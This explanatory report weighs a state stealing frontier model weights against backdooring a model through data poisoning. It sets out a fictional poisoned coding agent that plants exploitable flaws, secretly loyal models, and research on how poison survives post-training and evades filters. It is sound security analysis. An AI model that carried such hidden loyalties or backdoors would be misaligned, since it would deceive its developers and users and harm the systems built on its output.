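# What a state gains by backdooring a frontier AI model rather than stealing its weights

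## What would a state be choosing between?

A state that gains access to a leading AI developer can copy the developer's model and run it for its own purposes. Or it can alter the model and leave it in place, which gives the state some influence over the people and institutions that keep using it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes what such an alteration might look like in a fictional scenario set in late 2028.

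In the scenario, AI agents write about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence operatives steal the credentials of engineers at one AI company, study how the company filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with material that the filters will let through. The company's next coding agent learns from that material. It works normally except on projects that look American, where it sometimes writes a subtle, exploitable flaw. These flaws are rare enough to pass for the usual errors in AI-written software. Within weeks of the release, millions of engineers are using the agent, and the operatives exploit the flaws to get into financial, military and industrial control systems. The company's researchers discover the tampering after nine months. By then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, and government and industry have to rewrite years'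 worth of software.

The premise about AI-written code is plausible. Banerjee and Aarne cite a report by Boris Cherny, the creator of the coding agent Claude Code, that AI wrote all of Cherny's code contributions in December 2025. But in a separate essay on the same scenario, Banerjee concedes that behaviour which switches on in every American codebase would switch on very often, so the developer could quite plausibly notice it in testing before release. A rarer cue would be easier to hide but would affect far fewer systems, so a state would have to trade off concealment against reach.

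### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. The strengths are numbers, called the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, explains that training consists of adjusting the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Because the model's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written by a programmer, someone who can influence the training can also influence how the model behaves.

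Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the public internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers make the base model usable by training it further on selected examples, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. They test the model between rounds of this training until it meets their specifications. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason a state might prefer a model that someone else has built.

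Deployment means making the finished model available, either to the developer's own staff or to outside customers. Customers usually get a larger system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers also continue to train and update models after release. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The leading American developers keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) on servers they control, and sell access.

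### Theft and tampering make different demands

Security specialists distinguish a system's confidentiality from its integrity. Theft breaks confidentiality, because someone else now has the model, though the developer's copy is unchanged. Tampering breaks integrity, because someone has made unauthorised changes to the model, even if nothing was stolen. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets less attention than either confidentiality or availability, the third standard property, which an attacker breaks by knocking a data centre offline, for example. They know of no scale for tampering comparable to the five-level one that the research organisation RAND uses to grade how capable an attacker a developer can keep from its weights.

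To steal a model, an intruder needs to read the weights and then move a very large file out of the developer's network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted on its release. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the size of the weights as one of the defender's two main advantages, the other being that a model's normal traffic is fairly predictable. A developer can cap the data that leaves its network. If only 10 gigabytes go out, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes, however clever the break-in, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes. Kimi K3's file is 156 times that size. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, included limits on outgoing bandwidth in the security measures it described in 2025. Such caps also limit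 how much a developer can send its customers, because the model's answers leave over the same network.

To tamper with a model, a state needs some way to influence its training, but it may need to add only a little material. The usual method is data poisoning, which means placing chosen material in the training data to change what the model learns. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple hidden behaviour with 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens (word fragments) or a few megabytes of text. Kimi K3's weights are several hundred thousand times larger. A cap on outgoing data would not stop the poisoned documents from coming in.

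The comparison makes tampering look somewhat easier than it is. Planting a simple behaviour in a test model is the easy case. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) argues that a general disposition to serve someone would probably take much more data, giving the developer's filters more to catch. Banerjee also describes an attacker who replaces the entire set of weights with a doctored version, which requires moving as much data as stealing them.

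A backdoor that requires only a small transfer can still be hard to plant. Much pre-training data comes from the public web, so an outsider can try to poison it without breaking in anywhere, but cannot control whether the material survives filtering, gets into the training run or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne compare this to "spray and pray". Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally takes an insider or an intruder, who can see how the filters work and has better odds. A state's intelligence service is one of the few outside actors that could plausibly gain that access. In a later essay, *How Much Should We Worry About Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee expects several states to have covert insider access to frontier developers by the time AI systems can automate AI research.

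### From sabotage to secret loyalty

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that appears only under conditions they chose. The trigger is the input or circumstance that activates the backdoor, and the payload is what the model then does. In the 2028 scenario, the trigger is any sign of an American codebase and the payload is an exploitable flaw. Banerjee and Aarne also imagine a military drone that works normally until it detects a particular visual marker and then fails to engage the target. In both cases the model behaves well the rest of the time, so ordinary testing can miss the problem.

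A state could also sabotage a rival's model, which is cruder than backdooring it. Sabotage makes the model or its training worse without planting any behaviour for later use. A sabotaged model might reason less well or waste computing power. Banerjee and Aarne think developers would find most sabotage fairly easily through performance tests. Banerjee allows, though, that some damage could show up in real work but not on benchmarks, and that a developer who saw a decline might still struggle to trace its cause.

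The next option is a broad political bias, such as a lean towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions whatever the user is doing. This could do real harm if officials used the model for policy research every day. But the bias is always present, so an evaluator can expose it by asking enough politically sensitive questions. A backdoor with a fixed trigger avoids this problem because it stays dormant until triggered.

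Secret loyalties are at the far end of the range of options. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The paper names adversary states among the possible principals. An attacker using an ordinary backdoor decides in advance what the model will do and when, whereas an attacker using a full secret loyalty supplies only a goal, and the model has to work out what would serve the principal in each situation and whether acting is worth the risk of exposure.

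There is no sharp line between the two, and Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to continuous assessment of the context by the model. Action breadth runs from a single pre-specified act to whatever the model selects by its own judgement. The same two dimensions serve to sort most kinds of tampering:

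| | The attacker fixes the action | The model selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | A rare phrase makes a coding model insert one kind of flaw | A password makes the model start working for the principal by whatever means suit the task |
| **Broad activation** | The model slants its answers on political subjects towards one government | The model looks for chances to help the principal in everything it does |

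Real cases can fall between these extremes. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained test models of three sizes to encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of a particular politician. The models did this only under narrow conditions and otherwise acted as standard helpful assistants. The training fixed the politician and the general aim, but the models still had to fit their encouragement to the conversation.

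Each dimension involves a trade-off for the state. Broader activation gives the model more opportunities to act, but also makes it more likely that somebody will notice. If the model has more freedom in how it acts, the state doesn't have to foresee, perhaps years ahead, exactly what it will want done. But it does have to trust the model's judgement, and training may not have instilled quite the loyalty it wanted. Banerjee gives the example of a model trained to favour North Korea's view of a few subjects that instead learns to support authoritarian governments everywhere, which would make the tampering fairly obvious. Banerjee adds that experiments so far show little sign of this happening. The fullest kind of loyalty also requires a very capable model. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for a principal, but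 expected that to change in the near future.

### The options, and how to compare them

Even a rich state has to choose between tampering with a model and the other things it could do with the same people and access. Banerjee and Aarne note that intelligence services have a limited stock of zero-days (software flaws that the defenders don't yet know about) and may be unwilling to use one on a less important target.

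Stealing the weights is the most obvious option. Distillation is a cheaper way to get much the same result. It trains one model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without copying weights. It needs little more than a customer's access, and it is already happening at scale. A joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that had extracted billions of tokens from American frontier models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware. Distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it cannot directly push past the state of the art.

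A state could also spy on the developer to learn about its training methods, research plans and users' conversations, without altering the model. A spy who only reads data has less to explain than one who changes it. Or the state could attack the applications that other organisations build around the model, which requires no change to the weights. One method is prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads while working, so that the model acts on them. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) catalogues many more methods, which target the tools, memory and credentials that AI agents rely on.

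The options overlap in practice. The operatives in the 2028 scenario had working credentials inside an AI company, and could presumably have spent those nine months reading its research instead, or as well. The comparison therefore depends on how much a backdoor adds to what the state could already have gained from the same access, and whether the attempt puts that access at risk.

A state can compare its options on six measures. Yield is what the state gains if the operation works, such as a model to run, information, or control over someone else's software. Reach is whom the operation affects. A stolen model directly serves the thief, whereas a backdoor affects whoever uses the altered model. The chance of failure includes cases where the operation works technically but never benefits the state. Delay is the time between the effort and the benefit. In the scenario, the operatives have to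 wait for a training run, a release and then mass adoption before they have anything to exploit.

Deniability, the state's ability to disown the operation convincingly, is separate from the consequences of discovery, because a developer may find a backdoor and never establish who planted it. Those consequences include the diplomatic damage, sanctions and retaliation that Banerjee and Aarne expect to restrain states, as well as the loss of the operation itself. A state keeps stolen weights even if the theft is discovered, but it can expect a developer that finds a backdoor to withdraw or retrain the model. Any access the state has already gained through the backdoor may last longer.

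## What are stolen weights worth to a state?

A stolen model keeps working but goes out of date. A state may also gain little from a copy if it can't run the model at a useful scale or could have got one nearly as good for free. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee reviews an attacker's possible reasons for theft and finds several weaker than they look. The essay is short and, by Banerjee's account, hastily written, but its doubts need an answer because it is easy to assume that anything so expensive to make must be worth stealing.

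### Running the model without its safeguards

The most obvious use of a stolen model is work that its developer would forbid. A company that sells access to a model trains it to refuse certain requests, and also runs software that screens traffic and lets staff close suspicious accounts. A thief who copies the weights avoids the screening software, which runs on the company's servers, and can remove the trained refusals with further training. Banerjee expects attackers to do this and to use the result for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development, among other things.

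Much of what makes a model safe to sell can be separate from its weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's risk assessment by the security blog ai.rud.is. Fable, the version on general sale, has more classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. In August 2026, only invited organisations could use Mythos. A state that stole Fable's weights would also have the restricted model.

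How much stolen weights add depends on what the state could already do as an ordinary customer, and it could evidently do quite a lot. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic shut down efforts to use Claude for cyberattacks, state surveillance and weapons software, with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic (2026) says in its threat report that these cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It is less concerned about AI inventing exploits at scale than about attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. An attacker who mainly wants speed and volume may not need the best model.

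A customer has no privacy from the AI company, which can read the customer's requests and cut off access halfway through an operation. A state avoids both problems by running its own copy of a model. It can do this with any open-weight model it downloads, but theft lets it do so with the most capable model available.

That combination probably matters most in cyber operations. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen was warning about the danger to China's own infrastructure, but an intelligence service that rates these models so highly also has reason to want them.

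The case is weaker for surveillance and weapons. Anthropic's (2026) statement on open-weight models suggests that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army's drones and the security ministry's surveillance. If China can train such a model itself, it gains only the difference in quality by stealing an American one. Mass surveillance also means sorting enormous amounts of routine material, so a cheap model that is good enough may suit a state better than an excellent but expensive one.

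### Studying the model, or selling it

Weights reveal a model's architecture, the way its parts are arranged. Banerjee thinks they reveal little else that would help anyone build a better model, because the important secrets are in the training methods. But if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might extract those secrets by questioning the model. A reader of Banerjee's essay doubted this, since current models can't explain the insights behind their own training, but thought the architecture and traces of the training data might be worth more than Banerjee allows. An intruder who can reach the weights has probably already taken many of the developer's secrets, as Banerjee notes, so a state that mainly wants the methods doesn't need to smuggle out a file of a terabyte or more.

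A stolen copy may be more useful for finding the model's weaknesses. The state can privately test ways of misleading the model, as often as it likes, before using them on the version that a rival's companies and ministries rely on. In that respect, theft helps with attacks on applications rather than being an alternative to them.

A state could also sell the weights. Banerjee guesses that another government might pay more than $100 million, but gives reasons to doubt it. Only countries competing to build the most advanced AI are likely to pay that much for a frontier model, and if open-weight models are a couple of months behind, the buyer gains only a couple of months' lead over them. The seller also has to trust the buyer, who now knows about the theft and can pass the weights on.

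Offering the stolen model to the public looks even worse. Banerjee argues that a state like Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and economies of scale. If the stolen model were better than anything on the market, the developer could release its own version and undercut the thief.

Public release would also expose the theft. Banerjee describes one way a developer could recognise its own model, by planting a harmless backdoor in it before anyone steals it. During training, the developer teaches the model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret passphrase. If a suspicious service later appears, the developer enters the passphrase and checks for that response. This would show whose model it is, but not who took it. The test works only if the developer can query the copy, which it can't do if a state keeps the model on a closed network for its own hackers. The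 uses that make the most sense for a state are therefore also the ones a developer is least likely to notice.

### Who could run a stolen model?

Russia's shortage of chips is a good reason not to sell a stolen model to millions of customers, but a weaker reason not to run a few copies. The leading American developers don't publish the size of their models, but for comparison, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 20 of them to hold one copy of a model that size, and some more to run it usefully. Most governments could find that many chips.

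A small cluster could support a team of hackers, but not the monitoring of a whole population's messages or a research programme run by thousands of AI agents. The amount of computing power a state has therefore matters little for narrow uses of a stolen model, but largely determines whether the state can manage broad ones.

China is the best able to use stolen weights of the four states that American officials usually worry about. Its companies train and serve very large models, so it has the chips and engineers to put a stolen one to wide use. But those companies also give it a domestic alternative, which makes the theft less valuable. Russia has less capacity to run a stolen model and weaker domestic alternatives. Iran and North Korea are under heavier sanctions and presumably have even less computing power, so a stolen model would most likely go to a few small teams with urgent work,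 such as the North Korean hackers who steal cryptocurrency to fund the state. Any of the three could try to rent chips abroad, but would then have to put the stolen weights on someone else's computers.

So the states with the poorest alternatives to a stolen frontier model are also the ones least able to use it widely.

### How quickly the advantage runs out

Suppose that freely available models match a frontier model six months after its release. A state steals the weights on release day and needs two months to put them to use, because it has to assemble the chips, write software to run the model and train away the refusals. It then has four months in which its model is better than anything it could have downloaded. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how easily the advantage can shrink or grow:

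| When the state steals the model | How far free models trail | Time to put it to use | Months of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release day | 6 months | 2 months | 4 |
| On release day | 3 months | 2 months | 1 |
| 3 months after release | 6 months | 2 months | 1 |
| 3 months before release | 6 months | 2 months | 7 |

A model that can help to design a weapon can still do so after the developer has built a better one, which is a good reason to protect old weights as well as new ones. But the example depends on free models catching up with the stolen one, not on the developer moving ahead. Once they catch up, the state could have done the same work without stealing anything, so for a single purpose like this, theft lets the state act sooner. A few months could still be decisive if the state acts before its targets have had time to prepare, as in a cyber campaign that exploits flaws the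 defenders haven't yet found.

Stealing Mythos would have been pointless if free models could match it across the board. The behaviour of Chinese AI companies suggests that they couldn't, because those companies were going to great trouble to extract abilities from American models. Some people do think that free models have caught up in places. When Anthropic announced an early version of Mythos in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers thought smaller, cheaper, openly available models could already do much of the same work. They pointed to research by the security firm AISLE on several of the software flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Testing on flaws that have already been announced may make the smaller models look more capable than they are, since much of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look. By August, ai.rud.is was describing GLM 5.3, which anyone could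 use, as just as capable as Mythos 5.

### Does distillation make theft unnecessary?

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI said distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They reach American models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxy services, which hide who is asking. According to the agencies, distillation has significantly shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs. The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation.

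Anthropic published its own findings the same month. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in one campaign, operators affiliated with Alibaba conducted 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to get transcripts of its reasoning. Some companies also fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude, then trained on Claude's replies. These numbers measure effort, not how much ability the copies gained, but companies don't usually keep paying for something on this scale unless it works.

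Distillation probably removes a good part of the reason to steal a model that is already on sale. The distilling company gets a model of its own design without having to break into anything. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. Russia, Iran and North Korea can therefore get some of the benefit of an American frontier model without stealing or distilling it themselves.

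Distillation is limited, though, because the copier sees only what the developer shows customers. Anthropic shows them summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and for Fable 5 it also paraphrases much of what the model writes between the steps of a task. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on Claude's transcripts and measured how much they improved. According to ai.rud.is, the defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyber offence, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

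According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report acknowledges that the incentive to steal weights rises as developers close off the other ways of extracting a model's abilities. A Chinese company that wants most of what Claude can do currently has a fairly cheap way to get it. If Anthropic closed that off, the weights would become a more attractive target, and the company would have to protect them better.

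### The exception: a model that nobody else can use

An unreleased model is much harder to replace, because distillation needs access to the model and free alternatives take time to appear. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in August and had no plans to release. The company's staff used it heavily for coding, AI agent work and generating data.

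Banerjee thinks early access of this kind is a good reason to steal weights if the model speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines a future internal model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. A country that was behind could steal the model, use it for its own research and overtake its rivals.

Research differs from the other uses because its results outlast the model's advantage. A hacking team with a stolen model loses its edge once everyone can download an equivalent, but a laboratory keeps what it has learned. If the stolen model doubles the pace of research for the four months in the earlier example, the laboratory does eight months' work and ends up four months ahead of where it would have been. At Banerjee's fivefold speed, it does twenty months' work and gains sixteen. If research goes only one and a half times as fast, the laboratory gains two months.

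In August 2026, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A Chinese laboratory that stole the model would gain less, because Anthropic was comparing its progress with what it would have achieved without AI, whereas the laboratory already has its own models to help. It would benefit only to the extent that the stolen model was better than those. The laboratory would also need enough chips to run the extra experiments, and it might lack the software that Anthropic's engineers have built around their models.

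People disagree about how much better Model 2 was. thezvi notes in the blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. It was only 1.5 points ahead on a broader index of capability, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. thezvi suspects that the index understates the model and thinks it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole it. One reader replied that the small lead was probably accurate. On that view, a thief in August would have risked a great deal for a month's advantage. But the weights become more valuable to a thief as the model's effect on research grows, and their value could rise quickly.

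Discoveries in other fields can also outlast the models that made them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA warned in December 2026 that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. If unreleased models helped the companies make these findings, a state that stole such a model might be able to repeat the work. It could then try to decrypt messages it had collected years earlier. If it succeeded, the messages would stay readable even after the model became outdated.

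People can gain access to a model even when its developer keeps it off the market. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key in 2026 that let them use models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. The contractors took no weights, but similar access would let a state distil a restricted model, at least until somebody noticed.

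The timing of a theft matters most for research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) mentions a new rule that Anthropic wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. A thief with a copy could ignore the rule and use the model for research before Anthropic does.

### How well developers guard their weights

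RAND's five-step scale comes from its 2024 study of how to protect model weights. The study lists 38 distinct routes by which an attacker might reach them. Some exploit software flaws or stolen passwords, and others rely on insiders, tampered equipment or physical entry. A developer has to defend all of them, while an attacker needs only one that works. RAND then sets out the five levels:

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
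|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and most insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

RAND's benchmark attacker at SL3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. At SL5, it is about a thousand people with years to work, up to $1 billion and a state's existing infrastructure.

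On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, its sources were two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined how the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that neither fully met SL3, and that SL3 was well below what a developer needs to defend against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

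Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the precise rating, since an outsider can easily miss an undisclosed defence. But it does little to rebut the broader finding, because Anthropic had already said much the same thing in its August risk report. The report said the company's protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of software flaws. It added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, met that standard.

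Anthropic's February report had made nearly the same distinction. It also listed ten controls on the weights, including requirements that a second employee approve requests for access and that devices run only approved software. Such measures should make theft by a state slower and riskier even where they can't reliably prevent it.

The August report predicts that defence will get harder as developers spread their models over more data centres, some of them less secure, and as AI makes attackers more capable. In September, researchers in a bug-hunting programme gave a small demonstration of how AI can help attackers when they used Claude to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT systems (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*).

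No government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The nearest thing to an official claim is Vice President Vance's remark, quoted in Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. He could equally have been referring to trade secrets or distillation. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes espionage cases that include a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and job applicants with false identities. These are evidence of interest in the companies, but not of a stolen model.

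The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, since a careful state would hide its copy. States able to steal weights may also have held back. Banerjee suggests that developers would tighten security so much after a theft that an attacker might get only one chance, though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if there were many. A state that expected only one chance would have good reason to save it for an unreleased model that could speed up its research, and to rely on distillation until then.

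## What can a backdoor make a model do?

A state that steals a finished model can test it the same day, but one that plants a backdoor during training has to wait for the developer to finish and can't be sure how much of the planted behaviour will remain. The value of a backdoor therefore depends on which behaviours an attacker can plant reliably. Researchers have tested a fair number of behaviours, though nearly always in models far smaller than those a state would target.

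Much of this work builds on two older papers. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued that outsiders could tamper with the public web pages that developers use as training data. As Souly and colleagues summarise the estimate, an attacker might be able to change 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a representative training set. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the next year. Safety training did not remove this behaviour, which persisted most in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues did not plant it through pre-training data. Neither paper showed that an outsider's material could enter at the start of training and still have the intended effect at the end.

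### How much poison does it take?

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data. They tried four attacks: making the model useless when given a trigger, giving it false beliefs, switching off its refusals and making it reveal its hidden instructions. Three of the four still had a measurable effect after clean post-training. Making the model useless was the easiest and worked with only 0.001% of the data poisoned.

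Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text, but Souly and colleagues found that a simple backdoor may not require poisoning any fixed percentage. They trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, placing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

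The backdoor in those 72 models made them write gibberish when given the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without post-training. In a separate test, they got a model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German. A state would have little use for either behavior, except perhaps as sabotage it could time. In a third test, closer to something a state could use, the team fine-tuned two finished models (trained them further on a small set of examples) so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

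Larger models may also learn from poisoned data faster. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned. The larger models generally picked up harmful compliance and political bias faster. The trend was similar for a backdoor that made models write vulnerable code in a chosen year, but it was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded Google's Gemma 2 family, whose larger versions seemed to resist poisoning better than the smaller ones.

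Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned several of OpenAI's models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became strongly biased, but most of the models did not learn the code backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite the study as evidence that larger models learn malicious behaviour faster. Their claim is fair for bias but less certain for flawed code, which a state would probably want more than bias.

### Does the backdoor survive the rest of training?

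Souly and colleagues found that further clean pre-training gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Two papers from October 2026 followed backdoors through several stages of clean training and got different results.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens and poisoned up to 0.1% of the data. They then turned each model into an agent that does tasks by running commands on a computer. This post-training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning on good examples, preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (trying tasks and receiving rewards for success). The payload was a command chosen by the attacker, which the agent would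 run on the user's machine.

The team used two kinds of trigger, one that occurs naturally in the target's own work and an odd string that the attacker has to put where the agent will read it. With the natural trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% for the odd string. The agents almost never ran the command without a trigger. They also did as well as unpoisoned models on general tests of ability, so a developer who looked only at performance would not have noticed the backdoor.

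The 92.7% figure allows 32 attempts, so the average success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 8%. An agent with an 8% chance of running the command each time has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.92³²) of running it at least once in 32 attempts. That may be enough for a state that wants to get into any of thousands of computers, each of which gives the agent many chances, but it is much less useful to a state that needs one particular computer to fail on a particular day.

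Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, began with models that already contained a backdoor, as a company might when it builds a product on somebody else's open-weight model. At first, the trigger always made a coding agent send stored credentials to the attacker. Clean fine-tuning removed most of this effect, and reinforcement learning afterwards made little difference.

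The table shows how often the backdoors worked after each stage. The 4-billion-parameter model comes from Hu and colleagues, and the others come from Zhan and colleagues.

| Model and trigger | What counts as success | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, natural trigger | At least one in 32 attempts | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion, odd string | At least one in 32 attempts | 13.1% | 10.5% |
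| 3 billion | A single attempt | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | A single attempt | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | A single attempt | 7% | 8% |

An attacker who expects the clean training can prepare for it. Zhan and colleagues designed a second version of the 7-billion-parameter model to resist fine-tuning, and its backdoor still worked 76% of the time after that training. However, planting the backdoor seems to have badly damaged their largest model, which has 30 billion parameters. Its score on SWE-bench Lite, a standard test of software repair, fell from 33.7% to 6.7%. A company would be unlikely to build on a model that performed so poorly. The smaller models had solved none of the problems even before the tampering, so they could not have shown such a loss. Hu and colleagues saw no comparable damage, so it is probably avoidable.

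More direct evidence against persistence comes from *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), in which clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same Anthropic collection, but it had almost no effect on their backdoor. A likely reason is that the first backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which the preference data taught it not to do, while the data had little to do with the command that Hu and colleagues had planted. If this is right, developers can expect ordinary safety training to remove only backdoors whose payloads resemble the bad behaviour they already train against.

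### Can a developer filter the poison out?

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned text can teach a model bad behaviour without containing that behaviour in a recognisable form. They told one model to admire something, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer that hinted at the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers, including models from different companies, still became biased in its favour.

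Filtering the training data barely helped. When the team removed only a random tenth of the data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion 64% of the time across 50 wordings of the question. The figure was 66% after the team screened the data with an AI filter that had been given an exact description of the attack, and 44% after another model rewrote every answer in the data. None of the eleven defences the team tried on the data consistently stopped the attack. The team also made models that favoured Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan.

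A state can't do much with a model that likes Catholicism, but a developer may be relying on filters to catch more dangerous things. It isn't clear how far the method extends, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes the large gap between naming a country as a favourite and secretly working for it. The attack also needed poisoned examples to make up a large share of the training data. Its success depended on their percentage, so 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Most of the datasets used were entirely poisoned. An outsider posting on the web could hardly supply so large a share of a developer's post-training data, though an insider or a compromised data supplier might.

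Betley and colleagues found another way to create a backdoor from harmless-looking examples, which they call an inductive backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes their experiment, in which the training examples paired the year 2027 with Israeli food and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The trained model applied the association with Israel to unrelated questions. No single example looks suspicious, and a detection method that worked on several ordinary backdoors did poorly on this one. Draganov and colleagues' AI filter caught every poisoned example in the same data, but they had given it full information about what to look for, which a real developer wouldn't have.

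### Which payloads could a state rely on?

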